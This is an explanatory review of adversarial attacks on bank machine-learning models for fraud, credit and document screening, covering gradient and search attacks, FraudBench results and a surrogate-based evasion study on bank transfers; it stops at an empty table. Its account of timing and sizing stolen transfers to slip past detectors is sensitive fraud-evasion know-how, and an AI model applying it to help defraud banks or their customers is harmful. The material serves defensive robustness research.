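# Adversarial examples against machine-learning models for fraud screening, anti-money-laundering and financial document classification

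## How banks screen transactions and documents, and what an adversarial example is

Banks, card networks and lenders use machine-learning models to decide which payments, customers and documents need a closer look. Such a model takes a record, such as a card payment, and estimates the chance that it is fraudulent, suspicious or a bad credit risk. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the subject to work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks, and image recognition became the main area for testing them. Researchers turned to financial records later, and many of the methods they now try on those records were first developed for images.

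A bank runs several screening systems. Fraud scoring estimates, for each payment, the chance that a thief made it or talked the account holder into making it. Anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring examines weeks or months of account activity and produces alerts for analysts, who decide whether to report a customer to the authorities. Sanctions name screening compares the names on accounts and payments with official lists of people and firms that the bank may not serve, and must allow for variant spellings. Credit scoring estimates the chance that a borrower will not repay. Document intake sorts the documents customers upload and extracts names, dates and amounts, usually with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into characters.

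### A card payment and a payslip

*Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the Université Libre de Bruxelles's open textbook, the Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers of control for card payments. In the first, the shop terminal queries a server at the card issuer, which checks the PIN, the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit in a few milliseconds. The second layer consists of blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand and that use only the information in the payment request. A payment that passes both layers goes through.

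The remaining layers need more than the request. A raw record holds a time, an amount, a customer number and a terminal number, and most of that is useless to a model as it stands. For example, it has no bearing on fraud that 3548 is a higher terminal number than 1983. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* therefore computes features, the numbers that the model receives. Its fifteen baseline features include the amount, flags for nights and weekends, and the customer's payment count and average payment over the last 1, 7 and 30 days. The customer above, who comes from the book's simulated data, had already paid 123.59 and 77.34 that day, so the 24-hour features are a count of three payments, including this one, and an average of 82.48. When the customer pays 54.72 the next morning, the first payment has dropped out of the 24-hour window, and the average falls to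 59.52. The last features are the number of payments and the fraud rate at the terminal, with a lag of a week because banks learn of most frauds only after a complaint or an investigation.

The model uses these numbers to compute a fraud score between 0 and 1, alongside a set of hand-written scoring rules, and the bank compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the bank blocks the card or passes the case to an investigator, who phones the cardholder and labels the payment genuine or fraudulent; otherwise, the bank does nothing further. The investigator's label is added to the training data. In this arrangement, the score arrives just after authorisation and mainly protects later payments on the same card. A score can also determine whether the payment itself goes through. *Understanding Fraud Detection to Safeguard Financial Services in an Ever-Changing Threat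 Landscape*, published by the software vendor FICO, describes banks approving, denying or further reviewing each transaction based on the analysis.

A loan document goes through more steps. When an applicant uploads a photograph of a payslip, OCR software converts the image to text, a classifier identifies the type of page (payslip, bank statement, tax form), and an extraction model picks out the employer, the pay period and the net pay. The lender's software compares these with the figures on the application form. A credit model then estimates the risk of default from the income, the loan amount, the term and the applicant's credit-bureau record. Based on that estimate, the lender approves the application, refuses it or refers it to a human underwriter. One misread digit on the payslip can change this decision without any change to the credit model.

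### The formal definition

Write x for a record as a list of numbers, and f for the model together with its threshold, so that f(x) is either "fraud" or "genuine". An adversarial example is a second record x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The first condition keeps the new record close to the old one, where ε is the perturbation budget, the most the attacker may change. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, states the second condition slightly differently, requiring f(x′) to differ from the true label. The two versions are equivalent whenever the model classified x correctly.

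The usual measure of distance between the original and altered inputs is the largest change to any single feature, which lets the attacker change every feature slightly. Another measure is the number of features changed, regardless of how much. The features need a common scale, because 0.1 of a euro and 0.1 of a payment per day are not comparable. In *FraudBench*, a test suite for fraud and credit models, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) rescale each numerical feature by its standard deviation and set ε to 0.1. They describe this as a stress test, not a model of what an attack would cost a criminal.

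A small ε guarantees that a person sees the same picture when the input is an image, but it guarantees much less for tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, yet the applicant is a worse risk and a refusal would be correct. Real records also obey rules, and an attacker cannot change some of their fields, so being close to the original record is not enough to make an example usable.

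Attackers targeting a bank's model nearly always want it to classify a harmful input as harmless. Doing this without changing the trained model is called evasion. Poisoning corrupts the data on which the bank trains or retrains the model. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) consider evasion the more pressing threat to payment systems, because even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough transactions to shift a model that trains on so many. They note, though, that banks often give recent data extra weight when retraining, which makes poisoning somewhat easier.

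### How an attack finds the change

Logistic regression, one of the simplest scoring models, is enough to show the mechanism. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get z, and converts z to a fraud probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If a fraudulent payment has z = 0.8, its fraud probability is 0.69. That is above a threshold of 0.5, so the bank stops the payment.

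Now suppose the model has thirty features with weights of size 0.3, some positive and some negative. The attacker moves each feature by 0.1, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each move lowers z by 0.03, so all thirty together lower it by 0.9, to −0.1. The probability falls to about 0.475, and the payment passes. If the attacker controls only four of the features, z falls by 0.12 and the probability is still about 0.66. To get under the threshold, the attacker would have to move 27 of the thirty features by 0.1 each, or move the four by about 0.67 each, nearly seven times as far.

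*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) generalizes this. If a model has n features and the average size of its weights is m, the best attack that changes each feature by at most ε shifts z by ε × m × n, so the shift grows with the number of features. In the paper's demonstration, a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images in which each pixel had been moved by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack could change all 784 pixels in each image. With only fifteen inputs to change, an attack on a payment model would shift z much less, unless a few of the inputs carried very large weights.

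For models without such a simple formula, the attacker needs to know which way to push each feature, and the gradient supplies this. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a measure of how far the output of a model with parameters θ is from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL records, for each feature, how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the signs and takes a single step:

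x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

When y is "fraud", a higher loss means a lower fraud score. For logistic regression, the step is exactly the thirty small moves above, and no other change within the budget raises the loss more. For a neural network, the step only approximates the most damaging change, because the gradient changes as the input changes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with that by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

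xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the length of a step and Π is the projection, which returns the record to the permitted set whenever a step takes it outside. Under a budget of 0.1 per feature, the projection cuts a change of 0.13 back to 0.1. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using gradients alone will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, and testers have relied heavily on PGD since. The conjecture remains unproven, and the evidence for it comes from small images.

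Researchers disagree about why neural networks are so vulnerable to adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks behave too much like linear models, so small changes to the input add up as they do in logistic regression. A network of the common type consists of many linear pieces, and this argument assumes that the original and altered inputs lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the inputs lay on different pieces, and that the network changed pieces more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The logistic example is therefore exact for logistic models but only a rough intuition for networks, though FGSM works on networks whatever the reason.

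Tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which remains a common choice for fraud detection in production, combine many decision trees. Their scores change in jumps, so there is no gradient to follow. Zeng and colleagues therefore disregard gradient attacks as a measure of XGBoost's robustness and rely on methods that need only the model's outputs.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both require access to the model's internals. Attacks with this access are called white-box attacks, and NIST studies them mainly to test systems against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. If the model returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing inputs slightly and measuring how the score changes. If it returns only a decision, the attacker has to search along the boundary between the two outcomes by trial and error. According to NIST,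 recent methods usually succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

Querying a model repeatedly is easy when the target is an online image classifier. Against a bank, each query may be a payment on a stolen card, and the attacker sees only whether it is approved or refused, not a score. Even an approval is ambiguous, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, because an investigator may block the card later. Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks, in that the attacker knows, say, the list of features but not the weights. They matter in finance because much of the system consists of computed features that a customer never sees.

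An attacker who cannot query the target model freely can train another model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The attacker uses white-box methods to create adversarial examples against the surrogate, then submits them to the real system. Success depends on transfer, the share of adversarial examples made for one model that also cause errors in another.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured how often adversarial examples made for one model also fooled others, using several kinds of model trained on handwritten digits. A decision tree misclassified 87% of the examples made for a logistic model. Depending on which model the examples were made for, the tree's error rate ranged from 47% to 89%, and a neural network's from under 1% to 38%. An ensemble of five different models misclassified up to 44%. Papernot and colleagues then used a logistic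 surrogate trained with 800 queries to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96% and 89% of the examples respectively.

These numbers show that an attacker need not know what type of model the target is. They are a poor guide to the rate against a bank, since an attacker can change every pixel of a digit and the experiment used a single tree rather than an ensemble. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives a general range of a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

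### Measuring the damage when fraud is rare

Most of the image results above are error rates, but an error rate is nearly meaningless in fraud detection because fraud is so rare. The EU's banking authority put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at about 0.002% of the value of transactions in 2024, or €4.2 billion (EBA, 2025). The Fraud Detection Handbook uses 0.1% of the number of payments as an illustration. At that rate, a model that labels every payment genuine is 99.9% accurate and catches no fraud. An attack that got every fraud past a previously perfect detector would also be hard to notice from its accuracy, which would fall only from 100% to 99.9%.

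Precision and recall are more useful. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. A precision-recall curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold, and PR-AUC is the area under it. The usual way to compute the area is average precision, which weights the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there and adds up the results.

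The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* has an example with ten payments, two of them fraudulent. The model scores the frauds 0.9 and 0.35, and two genuine payments fall in between at 0.45 and 0.4. Flagging only the top payment catches half the fraud at a precision of 1. Catching the other half requires flagging the top four payments, which lowers precision to 0.5. Average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A random ranking would score about 0.2, the share of frauds in the data, so where 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, it would score about 0.001.

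An older measure is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of genuine payments wrongly flagged. A random ranking scores 0.5. Most of the curve covers alert volumes too large for any bank to handle. The Fraud Detection Handbook's test week had 58,264 payments, and a team that checks 100 a day gets through about 1% of them. In real systems the share is nearer 0.1%. The choice of measure can also change which model scores higher. A decision tree of unlimited depth beat a two-level tree on ROC area, 0.788 to 0.763, but scored much lower on average precision, 0.309 to 0.496. All these results come from simulated payments. On real card data, the Handbook's *Real-world data* reports much lower average precision, because fraud is both rarer and harder to detect.

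Results from Zeng and colleagues show how to interpret PR-AUC under attack. They trained a neural network on each of four public datasets, then attacked each network using a method related to PGD, with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 0.1.

| Dataset | Share of positives | PR-AUC, clean | PR-AUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.17% | 0.683 | 0.598 |
| Online payment fraud (IEEE-CIS) | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.075 |
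| Loan default (Lending Club) | 20.0% | 0.308 | 0.105 |
| Simulated card fraud (Sparkov) | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.005 |

In the second column, the clean score of 0.308 on the loans is only about one and a half times what chance would give, whereas the 0.683 on the card data is about 400 times chance. The card result is the least reliable of the four, because each test set contained only about ten frauds after the researchers' sampling, and the scores varied widely between runs.

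Under attack, the loan model's PR-AUC is 0.105, well below its random baseline of 0.20. If every defaulter ranked below every borrower who repaid, PR-AUC would be roughly 0.11, so the attack has almost completely reversed the ranking. However, the attack could produce records that no lender's system would accept, such as a loan whose instalment does not match its amount, interest rate and term.

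## Which changes to a financial record are possible

In the record of an ordinary loan, the amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months n determine the monthly instalment.

instalment = A · r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about 332.14. If an attacker lowers the amount to 9,500 and leaves the rate and term alone, the instalment must fall to about 315.54. Otherwise the record is invalid, and a simple check will reject it before the model scores it. FGSM and PGD do not enforce the formula that links these values, so they may well lower the amount and raise the instalment in the same step.

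A distance limit cannot prevent this, because ε restricts only how far each field moves, not whether the fields still agree. It works even less well for categories. Models usually receive a card type in one-hot form, with one column per type, a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. If Visa is (1, 0, 0), a budget of 0.1 per column permits (0.9, 0.1, 0), which is mostly Visa and slightly Mastercard, though no such card exists. A real switch to Mastercard changes two columns by 1 each, ten times the budget, so the limit rules it out even though a criminal who holds both cards can easily switch.

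Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, go further and question whether an altered record needs to be close to the original at all. They find no clear answer to whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible in the way a small change to an image is. A criminal who gets a $2,000 payment past the detector also wouldn't care that the amount is far from the original $200.

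### Validity, control and cost

An attacker can use a change only if the new record is valid, the attacker controls the fields that change, and the result is worth the cost. A change can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) defines a small formal language for the rules a valid record must follow. The language covers ranges (an income cannot be negative), permitted values (a loan has one of the terms on offer) and arithmetic relationships between fields. For loan records from the US lender Lending Club, the paper lists 94 range limits and ten relationships. Seven of the relationships, including the instalment formula, are non-linear.

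A record can obey every such rule and still look odd. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat plausibility separately from these rules, and give the example of an applicant whose stated income does not fit the stated job or expenses. No formula forbids that combination, but an underwriter may question it.

Whether an attacker can change a field depends on where its value comes from. A borrower can type a higher income into a form, but the credit-bureau entry reaches the lender directly from the bureau. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) mentions two other fields that the system fills in itself: the amount a customer has borrowed in the past and the discount rate on an online purchase. Researchers record these limits in a mutability mask, a list with a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for each that is fixed. The mask is harder to draw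 up for payments, because criminals alter raw payments while the model receives averages and counts computed from them. The attack in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, 2023) accounts for this difference.

The mask is always an assumption about what a particular attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change three features of an online payment, but 28 of the 33 features in a home-loan application. The mask would be different for someone who has taken over an old account or who works at the bank.

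### Keeping a gradient attack inside the rules

A constrained gradient attack is PGD with two extra operations. For the loan above, if loan amounts have a standard deviation of 5,000, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 500. One round goes as follows.

1. Gradient update: the attack proposes a change to every field, such as 800 off the amount, 10 onto the instalment and one missed payment fewer in the credit-bureau file.
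2. Mutability mask: the attack multiplies each proposed change by the field's 1 or 0 in the mask. The number of missed payments therefore stays as it was.
3. Projection to the budget: the attack cuts the change of 800 back to 500, which makes the amount 9,500.
4. Repair: the attack discards the proposed instalment and writes in 315.54, the value that the formula gives. In a one-hot block, it sets the largest column to 1 and the others to 0.

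The attack then computes a new gradient at the repaired record and repeats the process, usually for about ten rounds. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) applies the mask by setting the step to zero for every fixed feature.

Repairing the record last can push the change over the budget. If instalments have a standard deviation of 150, the budget allows a change of 15, but the repair moved the instalment by 16.6. An attack that repairs last therefore needs to measure the distance again at the end.

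Early attempts show why an attack has to apply the rules for valid records while it searches for changes. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a neural network with 4,000 Lending Club loans that it had classified as bad. Ordinary PGD changed the classification of 22.2% of them, but none of the altered records was valid. They then used a mathematical solver to look for the nearest valid record to each altered one within the budget. The solver usually found none, and the network correctly classified the few it did find.

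Their own gradient attack, C-PGD, turns rules into penalties. A record with nine open accounts but only eight accounts in total breaks the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, so it gets a penalty of 1. The attack subtracts such penalties from the loss it is trying to raise, and repairs violations of rules that are too irregular for a gradient. It produced valid, misclassified records for 9.85% of the loans. Raising the loss and reducing the penalties often require conflicting changes to a record.

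*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) rebuilt C-PGD as CAPGD (constrained adaptive projected gradient descent). CAPGD begins with large steps and halves them when the loss stops rising. It carries over part of the previous step's direction, repairs the record after every step, and runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. The paper tested CAPGD on five kinds of neural network, attacking only bad loans that the network had classified correctly and counting an invalid record as a failed attack. One network recognised 68.3% of the bad loans before the attack. C-PGD did not lower this figure, while CAPGD lowered it to 0.2%. For another network, CAPGD lowered the figure only from 66.4% to 55.5%.

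Leaving out the repair step weakened the attack on the Lending Club data but made almost no difference on the three other datasets, which concern phishing, botnets and hospital patients. TabNet, a neural network, detected 30.4% of the bad loans when the attack skipped repair and 6.3% when it included repair. A likely reason is that the loan data contain exact equalities, such as the instalment formula, which a gradient step almost never satisfies by chance.

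### Searching without a gradient

Attackers can search for adversarial examples when gradient attacks don't work. Tree ensembles have no gradient, and some sets of rules defeat gradient attacks even on neural networks. On the botnet data, which has 360 rules, the gradient attack CAPGD failed against all five networks.

MOEVA, the search method of Simonetto and colleagues, imitates evolution. It starts with identical copies of the original record. In each generation it combines pairs of records, randomly alters some of the features the attacker controls, and keeps the best candidates, judged by the model's score, the distance from the original, and the total penalty for broken rules. An instalment of 340 on the loan of 9,500 would add 24.46 to the penalty, before any rescaling, while one of 320 would add only 4.46. The search can therefore pass through invalid records on its way to valid ones.

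MOEVA worked far better than C-PGD. It found valid altered versions of 97.48% of the loans that the neural network misclassified, and of 41.51% that a random forest trained on the same data misclassified.

MOEVA has to query the model many times. In the 2024 experiments it ran for 100 generations with 100 new candidates in each, or 10,000 scores for one loan. A bank testing its own model can do this, but an outsider who submits applications one at a time and never sees a score cannot. CAA (constrained adaptive attack) reduces the computing time by running CAPGD first and then running MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. It was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, and it also measures the distance again at the end. Simonetto and colleagues recommend CAA as the minimum test for any new defence, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses it this way on a newer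 type of model.

The best evidence from a bank's own system is in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020), which tested the random forest that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, uses to decide on overdrafts. The model approves safe requests automatically and sends the rest to an employee, so an attacker gains by turning a rejection into an approval. The researchers treated 16 of its 46 features as changeable. Three existing attacks changed the decision in 17% to 80% of cases but produced no valid records.

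Their own search, a forerunner of MOEVA, combined four aims in one score. It weighted obeying the rules at 1,000, requesting a large overdraft at 100, changing the decision at 2 and staying close to the original request at 1. The search started from 4,000 correctly rejected requests. For 8.45% of them, it found at least one valid request for more than 1,000 currency units that the forest approved. Many led to several such requests, and the search found more than 13,000 in all.

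When the search dropped the aim of a large overdraft, it found valid approvals for 18.79% of the requests, but all were for less than 1,000 and would have been worth little to a thief. When it dropped the distance term instead, it changed more decisions, but every altered record broke a rule. Distance is a poor definition of what an attacker can do, but it helps a search stay near records known to be valid.

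The bank could also use the altered requests to make the forest harder to attack. After Ghamizi and colleagues retrained it on 4,000 of them, the same attack found nothing from 4,000 new starting points, but they did not try an attack redesigned for the new forest. The 8.45% figure also overstates what a real attacker could achieve, since the search could read the forest's probabilities, which customers never see, and ran for 10,000 generations per request.

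### Budgets in money

Kireev and colleagues replace the distance with a price. Every change to a field has a cost, the costs add up, and ε becomes the most that the attacker is willing to spend. In a second version the attacker thinks about profit. The utility of an altered record x′ is the gain from getting it accepted minus the cost of the changes,

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

and the attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. The budget then differs from one payment to the next. A criminal who wants a profit of at least $100 can spend up to $100 on disguising a $200 payment, and up to $1,900 on a $2,000 one.

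The attack tries every record that differs from the current one in a single field, moves to the one that improves the model's score most per dollar, and repeats this until the decision changes or the budget runs out. On IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 online payments, the attacker could change the card type, the email domain and the device type. The attack succeeded in 45% of cases with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit, averaged over a logistic model, XGBoost and TabNet. The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model.

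These profit figures are only as reliable as the price list, which the researchers estimated themselves. They also avoided fields that depend on each other, so their attack never has to satisfy a constraint like the instalment formula.

Kireev and colleagues define an adversarial example more broadly than most researchers. The usual definition requires the altered record to keep its true class, so that the model's new prediction is wrong. They drop this requirement because they consider any record a threat if the attacker can afford it and the model accepts it. This is convincing for payment fraud, since a payment on a stolen card is fraudulent whatever device it comes from. It is less convincing for credit, because a loan of 9,500 is a little safer than one of 10,000, and a model that accepts the smaller loan may be right.

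### What FraudBench found

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench to measure how much the treatment of these limits changes the result. It runs the same attack on the same models under four protocols:

- A: a CAPGD attack with no rules enforced.
- B: the altered records from A, after discarding the invalid ones.
- C1: the same attack with a repair after every step.
- C2: the repair together with a mutability mask.

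The repair in C1 recalculates the instalment for the Lending Club loans and restores the one-hot categories for IEEE-CIS and the simulated Sparkov card payments. The fourth dataset, of real card fraud, serves as a control because its publishers replaced nearly all the original fields with anonymous mixtures of them. This leaves no business rules to break, so A and B give identical results.

The table shows the results for undefended neural networks (FraudBench also compares defences). A valid flip is an altered record that obeys all the rules and is classified differently from the original. The counts are averages over three runs.

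| Dataset | Valid flips, B | Valid flips, C1 | Valid flips, C2 | PR-AUC, clean | PR-AUC, C1 | PR-AUC, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

A tester who attacks the Lending Club model and then discards the invalid records is left with about four successes and might conclude that the model is safe. With the rules built into the attack, the same budget produces 2,832.3 successes, roughly a tenth of the loans in the test set. Ghamizi and colleagues had a similar result at the Luxembourg bank, where attacks that ignored the rules produced nothing usable.

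The mask has opposite effects on the two largest counts of valid flips. On IEEE-CIS it cuts the count from 93.7 to 4.3, and PR-AUC returns almost to its clean value. On Lending Club the count rises. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the features an attacker can change and those the model relies on. A loan model depends heavily on what borrowers report, such as loan amount, term and income, whereas much of the signal in the IEEE-CIS payments comes from internal risk features that no customer can edit.

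Overlap explains why the mask does not weaken the attack on Lending Club, but it does not explain the rise, since a restriction cannot make an attack stronger. Under C1, 73.2% of the flips were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips, practically the same number as under C2. The rise therefore came from existing flips becoming valid. C1 repairs the instalment but does not stop the attack from breaking other rules, such as the one about open and total accounts. The mask presumably does, by freezing the credit-bureau fields that appear in those rules.

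The low count on IEEE-CIS is harder to accept as a measure of safety, because Kireev and colleagues succeeded about half the time on the same dataset by changing three fields. FraudBench's limit of 0.1 on each change may explain much of the difference. Under that limit, a one-hot column that starts at 1 cannot fall below 0.9, and one that starts at 0 cannot rise above 0.1, so the repair step always restores the original category and the attack can never switch a card type or a device. The attacker in Kireev and colleagues' experiment makes only this kind of switch. When Kireev and colleagues removed the three fields from their models, average accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, so the fields carry some of the signal. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained different models, but the figure of 4.3 applies only to an attacker who makes small numerical changes.

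FraudBench's flip counts also include changed predictions in both directions, which is a further weakness. The attack pushes each record away from its true label, so it makes defaulters look safe and reliable borrowers look risky. Only the first kind of error helps a dishonest applicant. The 2,832.3 flips may include many of the second kind, which are false alarms, but Zeng and colleagues do not separate the two. The 2024 experiments with CAPGD avoid this problem because they attacked only bad loans.

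The counts also come from only three runs, and Zeng and colleagues report no spread for them. This hardly matters for the difference between 3.7 and 2,832.3, but it matters for the difference between 17 and 13 on Sparkov. The budget for changes counts a tenth of a standard deviation the same in every field. But an applicant can easily overstate an income until the lender asks for a payslip, while a borrower who asks for a smaller loan gives up part of the money.

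The protocol can change which type of model looks best. Zeng and colleagues compared neural networks with XGBoost using Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. It makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. They also tested an ensemble that averages the scores of a logistic model, XGBoost and a neural network. On IEEE-CIS under protocol A, the neural network did best, with a PR-AUC of 0.109, and XGBoost did worst, with 0.037. Under protocol B the order reversed, with XGBoost at 0.548 and the neural network at 0.432. On Lending Club, XGBoost led under A, and the ensemble led narrowly under B, by 0.367 to 0.360. XGBoost came first under both protocols on the other two datasets.

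Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a model. Protocol A counts records that a bank's system would reject, and protocol B removes most of the attack. The neural network scores 0.432 under B and 0.433 with no attack, so B's ranking mostly reflects how well the models work on ordinary data. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack under C1 or C2, so their results don't show how XGBoost would rank against an attacker who follows the rules.

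## Attacks on payment fraud detectors whose inner workings are hidden

Most of the attacks described so far change the numbers that a model receives. A thief outside the bank can only submit a payment, and many of those numbers also depend on the customer's earlier payments. Often, no payment the thief could submit would produce the altered numbers.

Suppose a customer has already made transfers of €40 and €60 today, and a thief wants to send €500 from the same account. The model will receive a 24-hour count of three, a total of €600 and an average of €200. A gradient attack might show that the fraud would pass if the average alone were changed to €120. With three transfers, an average of €120 means a total of €360, so the thief could send only €260. Adding two transfers of €1 would lower the average to about €120 and keep the €500 transfer intact, but it would raise the count to five. If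 the thief waits until tomorrow, the customer's own transfers drop out of the 24-hour window and the average rises to €500.

Other features depend on records that the thief never sees. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues gave the example of the recent fraud rate at a shop terminal, which customers and fraudsters generally don't know. A thief attacking a real payment system therefore usually has to work without knowing the model or the values of some of its features.

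### Screening transfers with a surrogate

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues started from raw bank transfers, so they did not have to work backwards from features to transfers. Their attacker has taken over a customer's online account, for example with malware, and can read a month of past transfers, about 18 on average.

1. Train a random forest on bank data to serve as the surrogate.
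2. Choose how much to steal in each transfer.
3. List promising times. These are the moments just after each of the customer's past transfers, and just after that transfer drops out of a window of an hour, a day, a week or a month. A transfer at noon on Monday therefore suggests one o'clock that afternoon, noon on Tuesday and noon the following Monday.
4. Combine each candidate with the customer's history, compute the features and run the surrogate on them. Discard the candidates that it labels as fraud and send the others.

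The attacker fully controls only the payment's amount and time. The money goes to an account, usually held by a money mule (someone who passes on stolen funds), that the customer has never paid before, and this shows in the features.

The researchers used 548,833 transfers from 2012–13 and 470,801 from 2014–15, all from a large banking group. Both sets contained only genuine transfers, so the researchers worked with the bank's experts to design synthetic frauds, which made up about 1% of the total once added. They trained five detectors on the newer set: a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost, a logistic model and an active-learning system, which selects unusual transfers for analysts to label and trains a random forest on the labels. The sixth detector, BankSealer, was the one the bank was using at the time. It builds a profile of each customer's habits and ranks new transfers by risk.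 Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers, roughly the share that bank staff could inspect.

The experiment gave the attacker four levels of knowledge:

- Black-box: the attacker has the 2012–13 data and has to guess which features the bank uses.
- Black-box with data: the attacker has the detector's own training data but still has to guess the features.
- Grey-box: the attacker knows how the bank computes its features but has only the older data.
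- White-box: the attacker has an exact copy of the detector.

In scenario 1, the attacker aims to make 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 victims. The aim in scenario 2 is 10 transfers of €10,000 from each of 160 victims, and in scenario 3 it is five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 victims. In the table of black-box results, evasion is the share of the transfers sent that the detector let through. The second column shows how many of the synthetic frauds each detector missed when not under attack.

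| Detector | Missed without attack | Evasion, scenario 1 | Evasion, scenario 2 | Evasion, scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 60% | 62% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80% | 84% | 87% |
| Logistic model | 53.8% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54% | 71% | 84% |
| BankSealer | 88.5% | 95% | 81% | 75% |

Carminati and colleagues report that 60% to 100% of the attacker's transfers got through, although the active-learning system let through only 54% in scenario 1. The detectors also differed in how many ordinary frauds they missed. The attack raised the random forest's misses from about 4% to about 60%. BankSealer missed nearly nine in ten ordinary frauds, because the researchers kept the bank's settings, which treated mainly transfers from abroad as suspicious. In scenarios 2 and 3, it caught a larger share of the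 attacker's transfers than of the ordinary frauds.

Knowing more about the detector made little difference to the attacker unless that knowledge was complete. The evasion rate against the neural network was 85% to 89% with black-box access and 85% to 93% with grey-box access. In scenario 1, the rate against the active-learning system fell from 54% to 45% when the attacker had the bank's own training data. However, the black-box attacker knew more than the term suggests, because both datasets came from the same bank, and the surrogate and the detectors learned from synthetic frauds of the same design. The experiment doesn't show how well a surrogate trained on one bank's data would work against another bank.

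A white-box attacker evades detection 100% of the time because it can test transfers on a copy of the detector and send only those that pass. A more informative measure is the share of planned transfers the attacker could still send, which was at least 97% against the logistic model in every scenario but only 31% to 39% against the random forest. Carminati and colleagues treat the white-box losses as an upper bound on what a bank could lose, but this holds only for a thief who avoids every alert. In scenario 3, the white-box attacker took €7.7 million from accounts protected by the random forest, while the black-box attacker took €8.1 million by sending twice as many transfers and accepting some alerts.

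Scenario 3 brought in the most money against every detector, but it also had the largest target, €24 million compared with €4 million in scenario 1. Against the random forest, the black-box attacker stole 16% of the target in scenario 1 and 34% in scenario 3. By this measure, a few large transfers worked better than many small ones against every detector except BankSealer.

### Missed payments and detected victims

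The random forest missed 63% of the transfers in scenario 1, yet it raised at least one alert for 93% of the victims. One alert can expose the whole series, because an investigator who looks at the flagged transfer will see the others on the same account.

The surrogate approved 58.5% of the 20 planned transfers, so the attacker sent about 11.7 per victim. If each transfer independently had a 63% chance of passing, the chance that all of them passed would be 0.63^11.7, or about 0.5%, so the detector would catch about 99.5% of the attacks. The next table shows the same calculation for the other detectors that stopped some but not all of the transfers.

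| Detector | Transfers that passed | Victims detected, if independent | Victims detected, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
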